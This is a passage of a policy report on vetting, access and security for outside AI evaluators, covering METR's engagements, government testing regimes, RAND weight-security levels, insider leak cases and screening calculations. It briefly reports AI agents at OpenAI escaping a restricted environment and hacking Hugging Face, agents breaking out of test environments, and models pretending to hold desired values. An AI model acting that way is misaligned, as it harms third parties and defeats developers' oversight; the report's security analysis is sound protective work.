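ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* gives a very different account of the bottleneck. It reports that in February 2026 assessors had the capacity for 1,496 certifications but completed only 125 (8%), because few contractors were ready, and that they spent much of their time giving advice and running practice assessments. On this view, thousands of extra assessors would mostly have been idle.

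I doubt that the capacity was so large. With fewer than 600 assessors working in pairs, each pair would have to complete about five certifications a month, each covering 110 requirements. That might be possible for very small companies but seems optimistic as an average. But if the figure is right, the assessors could complete about 18,000 certifications a year, slightly more than the peak demand of about 16,000 that KLC projected for the middle years of the rollout.

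### Vetting, skill and timing as causes of the shortages

Vetting accounts for little of the cost of CMMC. Even if an assessment firm had to pay for five Tier 3 investigations at $735 each, the total would be $3,675, spread over every audit those five people carried out.

Delay is a more plausible cause, but a six-month wait for vetting could not by itself have kept the number of assessors below 600 until early 2026. The department had announced the current version of the scheme more than four years earlier, in November 2021. Vetting could still account for a late start by each new assessor. A contractor's Secret clearance takes over six months on average, and an assessor investigated to the same depth could wait about as long. Each firm also has to pass its own security assessment before it can earn anything from certifications.

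The slow and uncertain rules probably did more harm. Level 2 self-assessments entered contracts only in November 2025, and mandatory outside audits were to follow a year later. A firm that hired and trained ten assessors in 2022 would have paid them for years without a dependable market. The suspension then removed the expected demand four months before it was due, which will make firms more cautious about investing in assessors.

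Large contractors made matters worse by demanding Level 2 audits from all their suppliers, regardless of what information they shared, although the department had originally estimated that 63% of defense contractors would need only a Level 1 self-assessment. Camejo describes small companies preparing for expensive audits they did not need under the rules, while others rushed to install protections their contracts had required for nearly a decade. Both groups then tried to book auditors before the same deadline, which would have produced a queue even if every competent assessor had passed vetting years earlier.

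Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who attributed the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy for small firms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, also cites a shortage of assessors. Neither account cites the background checks as a reason. This is only weak evidence that the checks played no part, because people who gave up on becoming assessors had little reason to answer a consultation for contractors. None of these sources gives the number of otherwise qualified people waiting only for an investigation, which could settle the matter.

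Vetting clearly reduced the supply of inspectors in Banbury. The Oversight Board named two obstacles to hiring, the national shortage of cybersecurity skills and the requirement that recruits be UK nationals able and willing to obtain Developed Vetting. The network operators mentioned a third, that candidates had to be willing to work in Banbury.

The 2015 hiring figures allow a rough estimate of how many recruits the centre lost because of vetting. If the 67 ineligible people were among the 359 applicants and were as able as the rest, they would have received about three offers, since the other 292 received 12. The eligibility rules would then have prevented about a fifth of the offers the centre could have made in those nine months. The true loss could be smaller if the agencies had sent weak candidates. I think it was larger, because the calculation leaves out everyone who saw the requirement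 in the advertisement and never applied, as well as the recruits who resigned over the questionnaire.

Lack of skill eliminated many more applicants, but the figures do not fully separate the two causes. The board said it lost candidates to both the "rigorous application process" and the clearance requirement, but not how many it lost to each. Three people also turned down offers, possibly because of the pay, the location or the prospect of a long interview about their private lives.

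The centre partly remedied the problem by dividing the work. Its analysts were rare specialists, so from 2015 it planned to have ordinary software testers run the automated product tests and keep the analysts for difficult research. Staff numbers rose by more than half over the next six years under the same clearance requirement, so the requirement did not prevent growth. But Huawei also raised the budget and the centre used more recruitment agencies, so the figures do not show how much dividing the work helped.

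Banbury is the better guide of the two schemes to how many AI evaluators vetting would exclude, because its staff did difficult research on another company's code. But its applicants came from a labor market where many people already expected to need a clearance, and some of them were at a recruitment fair for jobs that require one. A rule that prevented a fifth of Banbury's possible offers would probably exclude a larger share in a field where many of the best researchers are foreign nationals who have never considered applying for a clearance.

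## How AI evaluators are vetted and housed today

Most AI evaluators work only under a contract with the developer whose model they test, without a government sponsor like the one in Banbury. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these contracts as bespoke and says their terms are rarely public. It also says developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

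The developer usually decides how to vet an evaluator's staff, which computers they use and where they work. No common standard guides these decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings, and no settled system for funding them. Government testers work under different rules, because officials choose and vet their own staff.

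### Testing through an interface

Most outside evaluators test models remotely, without entering the developer's building. They use an API, an interface that lets their programs send prompts to the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues note that developers have given evaluators remote access to unreleased models and to versions without the usual safeguards. The developer gives the evaluator a credential called an API key but keeps the model's weights.

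Anyone who copies an evaluator's access key can use the model until the developer cancels the key, so the developer has to trust the evaluator's computers as well as its staff. In defense work, an official would accredit the room where a verifier uses such a key. A remote AI evaluator works from its own office or a rented cloud server and is largely responsible for its own security.

METR has given an unusually detailed account of how it handles that responsibility. It has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means that an outside auditor has examined the design of its security controls as of a particular date. METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

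| Category | Information | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results already released | |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, and reasoning that the developer hides from users | Keys to private models, hidden reasoning or models without production safeguards |
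| Highly sensitive information | Model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | |

METR keeps the last two categories behind information barriers, so a researcher who works only with public models cannot access them. This is a private need-to-know rule that doesn't involve a security clearance. METR's examples for the categories don't include model weights, which is consistent with developers never handing them over.

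Two security incidents in 2026 tested these controls. In March, a METR researcher without sensitive access was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the researcher's application switched off its login check, and an attacker took an API key for public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations produce heavy traffic and frequent error messages. It also had no way to cap spending on that key.

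In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to contain only outputs from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive outputs. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the flaw or read any non-public data.

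The information barrier limited the damage in March because the researcher had no sensitive credentials for an attacker to steal. In May the barrier had already failed, because someone had put sensitive records on the wrong side of it. METR then separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a security lead and tightened its rules on using personal devices and servers. It also formally required a security review before any researcher could put an application on the public internet. These measures all concern machines, credentials and working habits. METR's account does not discuss background checks, and a check on the researcher would probably not have prevented the March theft, which began with an honest mistake.

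### Three weeks at Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, the developer takes over much of the responsibility for security. The evaluators come to its offices, where it can log what they open, stop them from taking files home and require them to use its computers. It doesn't have to send a sensitive credential to another organization's network. But an evaluator in the office may overhear a conversation or see a screen unrelated to the assessment.

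METR did the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems at Anthropic in March 2026. It sent one staff member for three weeks to test some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, a much narrower task than reviewing the company's safety practices. Charnock and colleagues describe the assessment as a one-off with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. They found no formal procedure in METR's public report for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix a problem.

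METR used the findings in a wider study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information. METR thanked the companies for more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had allowed. But Charnock and colleagues note that the published report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

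### Six days at OpenAI

The second engagement was an investigation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved.

beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of the team's report, lists three members: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Charnock and colleagues, the original plan was for two days, and OpenAI agreed to two further visits so that the team could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of its report.

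Although the investigators worked on site at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had to rely largely on records that OpenAI supplied, and there were so many that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A longer stay or a larger team would have helped with the volume of records, but only OpenAI could lift the restriction on querying the model.

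OpenAI also asked the team to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators wrote that they had focused "mostly" on those dates. Their 91-page analysis came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, which also covered events before the attack and in the days after it.

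The agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. OpenAI seems to have used this right sparingly. The team stated that, apart from the places marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to the two organizations. The investigators had disclosed limits on the model and the infrastructure data, but the senator's question is not evidence that OpenAI hid anything.

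The published accounts of the two engagements do not appear to mention background checks. The companies may have run checks privately. They may also have relied on reputation, since METR had worked with both before and the field is small enough for a developer to know many of the evaluators. Relying on reputation gives some protection against careless or dishonest people, but newcomers have no reputation to judge, and the practice can favor evaluators whom the developer finds agreeable.

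One advantage of this informality is speed. The investigators published their report 44 days after the period they studied ended. If OpenAI had required new Secret clearances and the team had applied on July 14, they would have waited until late January 2027, assuming the contractor average of 197 days. A developer that wants formally vetted investigators therefore has to vet them before an incident occurs.

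### What the chief executives promised

Anthropic has moved from single engagements with outside evaluators to a standing commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. He committed Anthropic to this unilaterally and called on governments to require it of the other companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) dates the commitment to September 12.

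Amodei's evaluators would have a wider job than METR's visitor in March. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models, including how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. The comparison is imperfect because a bank supervisor works for the state and the bank cannot end the arrangement.

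Charnock and colleagues report that Amodei's promise included desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the internal teams that assess risk. The laptops are probably the most useful for security, because the company can monitor them and lock them remotely. The permissions matter most to the quality of the work, since evaluators cannot list in advance everything they will need.

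OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar commitment in a post on X, promising independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea but did not promise to do it. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, though they could keep that pledge through remote testing alone.

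### The team inside Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace for the team's six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto over publication.

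Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators also include expertise in assessing frontier models and an understanding of how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to have the values its developers want. Evaluators should also be independent, so they should not own shares in the company they assess. The independence requirement is closer to the conflict-of-interest rules for experts in patent cases than to a clearance investigation. Finding a hidden tie to a foreign intelligence service would need a different sort of check.

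Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has also held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's part of the work, which covers testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

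Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows how much freedom a private arrangement gives the developer. Accenture's parent company is incorporated in Ireland, so a US facility clearance for its evaluators would involve a review of foreign ownership, control or influence. Anthropic needs only a contract to let them in. It can also choose a firm with many other commercial interests in AI. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy the technology, and a developer would need to check a firm like that for other conflicts of interest as well as shareholdings.

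Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Tests that depend on Anthropic's internal systems may be hard to repeat, because another organization can rerun them only if Anthropic gives it access too.

### A publication right with heavy redactions

METR's November 2026 assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

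METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so an outsider who accepts METR's conclusions also accepts its judgment on ambiguous material.

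This is better than the unmarked omissions in the spring report, because readers know there is a gap and roughly how much depends on it. They still can't check the reasoning, and vetting METR's staff more strictly would not help, because the staff had already seen the evidence. The redactions keep the evidence from people who read METR's website, including Anthropic's competitors.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full text to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Government readers might well need some form of vetting to see the full text. Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance for audits, based on how much auditors must take on trust from the company. In January 2026, they considered the lowest level the peak of current practice. Employee-like access could bring an assessment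 closer to the second level, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements.

Amodei now wants a law to require such arrangements, and includes embedded evaluators among five principles for frontier AI legislation in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Until Congress or a state passes such a law, Anthropic can change the terms or end the arrangement, subject to any contract it has signed with METR.

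### Government testing in the United States

The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials said the agreements were based on Biden-era agreements that the Trump administration had renegotiated, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026).

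The center also tests models in classified settings, where the usual rules on clearances and need-to-know apply to everyone who takes part. The developer does not choose or investigate these people, so it has to rely on the government's vetting to protect its model. The government also has to decide which of the developer's staff may learn the results. If the test questions are classified, an uncleared engineer at the company may be told that the model failed without being shown the answers that caused the concern. That would make the problem harder to fix, so the developer has a reason to want a few cleared employees.

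In June, President Trump ordered officials to complete a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework is voluntary and gives the government access up to 30 days before a release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer might still hesitate to refuse. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

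Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Semafor reports in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies on it. The administration then declined to publish it (Fortune, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In early November, it was still refusing to give information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

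According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the arrangement, the secrecy extends to which companies are covered, the criteria for evaluating a model, who the "trusted partners" are and who can get early access to the models. It adds that nobody outside the process knows who the evaluators are. An evaluation firm hoping to become a trusted partner could not learn from public documents whether it needed a facility clearance, cleared staff or American owners. It would have to ask officials, and a small nonprofit might not know whom to ask.

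There is a case for keeping some of this secret, since a developer could train its model to pass a published list of test questions. That argument doesn't apply to the testers' qualifications. The Air Force keeps its test plans secret but publishes its rules on who may examine nuclear weapon software, and the White House could do the same for AI.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 deals with the government helping companies vet their personnel. This help could matter for embedded evaluators, who have much the same access as employees and could do similar damage. But they work for another organization, so a developer that wanted the government to vet them would first have to establish whether they count as its personnel.

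### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is part of the government, so its evaluators go through civil service checks. In its 2025 job advertisements, the institute required the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. This is a pre-employment check rather than a full clearance. The institute strongly preferred candidates who could also pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, and it specified in the advertisement if a post needed a higher level of clearance.

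These requirements are much lighter than Banbury's. The institute also encouraged people who did not meet the usual nationality rules to apply. Both bodies examined the products of private companies for the British government, so the difference seems to reflect a choice about recruitment as well as the sensitivity of the work. The advertisements are a year old, and the institute may have changed its requirements as models became more dangerous.

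The institute differs from METR in that an official who leaks a developer's secrets may face discipline or prosecution as well as a lawsuit, and the state has an interest in finding out who did it. Vetted officials still need secure computers, and in October 2026 the institute published its own account of securing the environment in which it tests models. Like METR, it has to protect that environment from outside attackers and from the models, now that AI agents have broken out of test environments at several companies.

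### Rules on evaluators' qualifications and security

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Charnock and colleagues note that Appendix 3.5 requires companies that sign the chapter to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" assess their models.

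The code sets three conditions for an adequately qualified evaluator. The evaluator must know the relevant risk well and have the technical skill and experience to test models for it. It must have appropriate information security protocols. If it needs commercially confidential information, it must have agreed to protect that information. The code does not mention citizenship or a government clearance here, so a French academic group and an American nonprofit could qualify on the same terms.

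Developers can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the second exception, a developer that interpreted "appropriate" security very strictly could reject most small evaluators and then report that nobody suitable was available. The code reduces this risk by suggesting a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days, which would at least leave evidence of who applied.

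Evaluators who qualify should receive adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, this can include data on the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer has to consider the security risk of such access and take suitable precautions. It may not store or analyze the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. This limits its ability to supervise remote evaluators by reading everything they type, which is one of the easiest ways to do so.

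Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the relevant section of the law. The developer must also publish how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Auditors who judge how a company protects its weights will need to see some of its most sensitive systems every year.

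The EU code comes closest to a personnel rule in its provisions on insider threats, which call for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to read or alter unreleased model weights. A remote evaluator with an API key would normally fall outside that description and need only the security protocols and the promise of confidentiality. An embedded evaluator whose permissions reached the systems that control the weights would probably count as a contractor and need a background check before getting access.

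## How much vetting would protect model weights

How much background checks on evaluators would protect a model's weights depends on how the weights are likely to be stolen or leaked. Vetting may keep out a spy, but it does very little to prevent an honest evaluator from losing a password.

### What developers fear

Hurel and colleagues listed what could go wrong when a developer lets outsiders examine a closed model. They based the list on three online workshops that RUSI's Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce held between October and December 2025. Their work reflects the views of 39 experts, including people from evaluation firms and frontier developers.

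The list has seven risks and also includes weaponization, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome. The judgment about vetting in the last column of this table is not the taskforce's.

| Risk | What happens | Would vetting evaluators help? |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | A lot against a dishonest or recruited evaluator, but not against a hacker |
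| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model | Somewhat, though honest people also let things slip |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | A lot, if the likely culprit is an evaluator who can change the weights |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets around the model's safeguards | Little, since ordinary users can try this too |
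| Accidental exposure | A mistake makes sensitive material available | Very little |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's password or access key | Very little |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it | Very little |

The taskforce's list of controls includes personnel screening only as a defense against model theft, and third-party vetting only as a defense against weaponization. The taskforce recommends hardware security keys and multifactor authentication to address stolen credentials, and credentials that expire automatically to address access left open.

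Hurel and colleagues also produced an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. Permission to read a model's internals, including its weights, rates high for both theft and accidental exposure. Vetting would reduce the risk of theft but leave the risk of accidental exposure almost unchanged. Permission only to send prompts rates medium for theft, because an attacker could use the answers to train an imitation.

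These ratings are expert opinions, and nobody has measured how often the events occur. A risk rated "high" could occur in one evaluation in ten or one in ten thousand. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the examples come from outside third-party evaluation. Google funded the project, which might have encouraged the group to see outside access as dangerous. But evaluators also took part, and the paper argues for well-protected access over blanket restrictions.

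METR's stolen API key and exposed database are a small test of the list. Neither incident involved a dishonest evaluator, but METR could not have reported a spy it had not detected.

### Where insiders enter RAND's security levels

The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) studied how developers could protect their model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom specialized in insider threats, and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop.

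| Level | Attackers | Treatment of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Outside the threat model |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Outside the threat model, though RAND calls them one of the biggest remaining risks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems |
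| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Closer monitoring, occasional integrity tests and a reliability program like the one for US nuclear weapons staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody may work with the system alone |

Screening is a small part of SL3. RAND puts more emphasis on reducing the number of people with access and making the weights hard to copy. It suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Some of the experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

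RAND also lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. Vetting individuals directly addresses three of them: bribing or persuading an insider, extorting one, and placing an agent among the job candidates. This count understates the value of vetting, because some methods are much more likely to work than others and the experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. But a developer that vetted everyone perfectly would still have to defend against the other 35.

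At SL4, RAND would never allow third parties access to the weights or to the protected system that stores them. An outside evaluator would therefore have to work through an interface, even with a Top Secret clearance. A developer with embedded evaluators would first have to decide whether someone with a company laptop and an employee's permissions still counts as a third party.

### Leaks by people who had permission

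In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model to study. Someone then posted the full model, including the weights, on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure. Meta did make a mistake, but whoever uploaded the files probably did so deliberately.

A background check would probably not have identified the person who leaked Meta's model weights. Investigators look for debts, crimes and foreign ties, which don't distinguish people who think AI models should be free for everyone. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a file, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Screening out half of the leakers would reduce that only to 39%. Meta could have prevented this kind of leak by keeping the weights on its own servers, though this would have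 made the research less convenient.

RAND says an incident involving the French developer Mistral in January 2024 was arguably the second irreversible leak of a leading model. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the developer had already given outsiders a copy.

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is closer to the theft that developers fear. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. While still at Google, he secretly discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own company. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

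In August, a judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld his trade-secret conviction. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found that evidence of an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing the remaining conviction.

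A check before Google hired Ding could not have found his business dealings, because they had not yet begun. Later checks might have found them if he had disclosed them or investigators had searched Chinese company records. Google had a better chance of catching him by detecting his uploads, which continued for eleven months. The case is also weaker evidence about model weights than it first appears, because he took documents about Google's AI hardware and software rather than weights.

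Some of the most damaging leakers had already passed much deeper vetting. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor with a Top Secret clearance, gave journalists a huge collection of the agency's documents in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member with the same clearance, posted classified documents in an online chat group and received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024. RAND cites the older cases of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who said he had spied for money, and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America.

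Snowden said he acted in the public interest, and Teixeira seems to have wanted to impress his friends. A review of bank records might help find someone like Hanssen, but it would be of little use against the other three.

Famous vetting failures don't show how often vetting fails. The US government has nearly four million people in continuous vetting, and very few of them are known to have betrayed it. But most people would never steal secrets even without screening, so the small number of known betrayals doesn't prove that the screening works.

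### How well screening predicts betrayal

An agency could measure the accuracy of its clearance investigations only by giving some rejected applicants access to secrets and seeing what they did, which no agency is likely to try. Undetected spies also make the screening look better than it is, because they count as successes.

Research on polygraph tests, which some agencies use in vetting, suggests how hard it is to identify spies. In 2003, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 innocent people. If the test were set to fail fewer people, only about 39 innocent people would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. A full investigation uses much more information than a polygraph and may do better, but it faces the same trade-off.

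RAND was unsure how well integrity tests predict misconduct but noted that at least some deter it. The 2026 proposal *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the danger from insiders. Foreign agents are especially hard to catch, it says, partly because a capable intelligence service can train candidates for sensitive jobs years before it chooses a company to target. These candidates may have excellent qualifications and nothing suspicious on their records.

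A foreign intelligence service can also recruit someone who would never knowingly help it. RAND points out that recruiters can hide who they work for and adapt their story to the target's beliefs. An evaluator who thinks AI is advancing too fast might get a request from what looks like a safety campaign, and one who favors transparency might hear from someone posing as a journalist. A background check before the approach would correctly find that both evaluators were honest.

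*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is more favorable to deep vetting. It argues that ordinary commercial checks, which typically cover criminal records and past employment, cannot reveal vulnerability to blackmail or troubling contacts with foreign intelligence. Government investigators look for both. This is a good reason to expect deeper checks to catch more people, but the paper doesn't estimate how many more.

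The same project asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities for AI security. Government-style background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. Confidential computing, a way to protect weights while a computer is using them, came fourth for importance. Several of the project's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, including the evaluation firm Irregular, but the rankings came from the participants.

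### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how a low rate of theft affects screening. Suppose 200 people apply for access to model weights to evaluate the models, and 1 in 1,000 such people would steal the weights. Screening catches half of the would-be thieves and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else.

If one in 1,000 evaluators would steal model weights, a group of 200 would include 0.2 thieves on average. Screening that catches half of thieves would reduce that average to 0.1, and the chance of admitting at least one thief would fall from about 18% to just under 10%. If the screening also wrongly rejects 5% of honest evaluators, it would turn away about ten of them, and about 99% of the people rejected would be honest.

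The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Expected thieves removed | Honest evaluators rejected | Honest rejections per thief removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 would steal | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 would steal | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Screening catches 90% of thieves | 0.18 | 10 | 56 |
| Screening catches 10% of thieves | 0.02 | 10 | 500 |
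| Screening rejects 2% of honest people | 0.1 | 4 | 40 |

The rate of theft matters most and is the hardest to know. If 1 in 1,000 people in US continuous vetting leaked secrets, there would be nearly 4,000 leakers, far more than the public cases suggest. But those people have already passed an investigation, and few of them have access to anything as valuable and as easy to use as the weights of a leading model. The 10% detection rate might be realistic for trained foreign agents. The 2% rejection rate is similar to the share of US clearance cases that end unfavorably.

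A hundred honest rejections for each thief removed sounds like a terrible bargain, but it may not be. Let *p* be the share of candidates who would steal, *s* the share of thieves that screening catches and *f* the share of honest people it rejects. If a theft costs *L* and the loss of an honest evaluator costs *V*, screening is worthwhile when

*s* × *p* × *L* > *f* × (1 − *p*) × *V*.

With the original numbers, screening pays for itself when *L* is more than about 100 times *V*. If losing an honest evaluator costs $1 million, a theft would have to cost more than about $100 million. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Gekker and colleagues say a model's weights could be worth billions. Theft could also endanger the public, which would raise *L* further.

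This is the strongest argument for screening, but it generously assumes that every thief who passes would succeed and that the loss from rejecting an evaluator is modest. *V* could be enormous too if the rejected person was the only one likely to notice a dangerous flaw in the model.

### Making the weights hard to copy

A developer can also let evaluators use the weights without being able to take them away. RAND describes three ways to do this at SL3.

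The first is a narrow software interface that the security team has reviewed. It might accept text and return the model's answer, or let a researcher fine-tune the model without seeing the weights. It needs careful design, because even a function that returns one weight at a time could let someone copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

Under the second option, researchers can run any code they like on a secure server, but the server strictly limits how much data comes out. RAND suggests a limit of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to remove a 1-terabyte model. A compressed or partial copy might be enough for a thief, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. Removing a copy one-tenth the size would still take more than eight years.

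Fifty researchers working together could remove the full terabyte in 20 months, so a developer also needs to limit their combined output. RAND gives the example of 1% of the weights' size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes, less than one researcher's annual quota, so the developer would have to reduce the quotas to stay within that limit.

RAND's third option is an isolated room, where researchers can work with the weights directly but cannot connect to a network or bring in a storage device. This gives evaluators the most freedom, but it is the most expensive option to expand and creates the same problems with tools and notes that verifiers have in classified rooms.

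Suppose one of these arrangements stops 95% of attempted thefts. In the example with 200 candidates, the expected number of thefts falls from 0.2 to 0.01, and no honest evaluator loses the job. Adding the original screening would reduce it to 0.005 but would still reject ten honest people, or now 2,000 for each theft prevented. If losing an evaluator costs $1 million, the screening would be worthwhile only if a theft cost more than $2 billion.

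The 95% figure is also invented, and a software fault could make the true figure much lower, which is a reason to keep some vetting as a second line of defense. But limits on copying, unlike vetting, also work against a hacker who has stolen an honest evaluator's credentials.

Confidential computing would make these limits harder to get around. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's responses. In mid-2024, RAND said that the technology was not yet ready for production use and that the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. The participants in Gekker and colleagues' project still ranked implementing it as a priority in 2026, so developers probably had work left to do.

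RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, requires full access to the weights. Under the first two options, evaluators would therefore have to rewrite some of their tools, and an interface that is too narrow could prevent the white-box tests they were given access to run.

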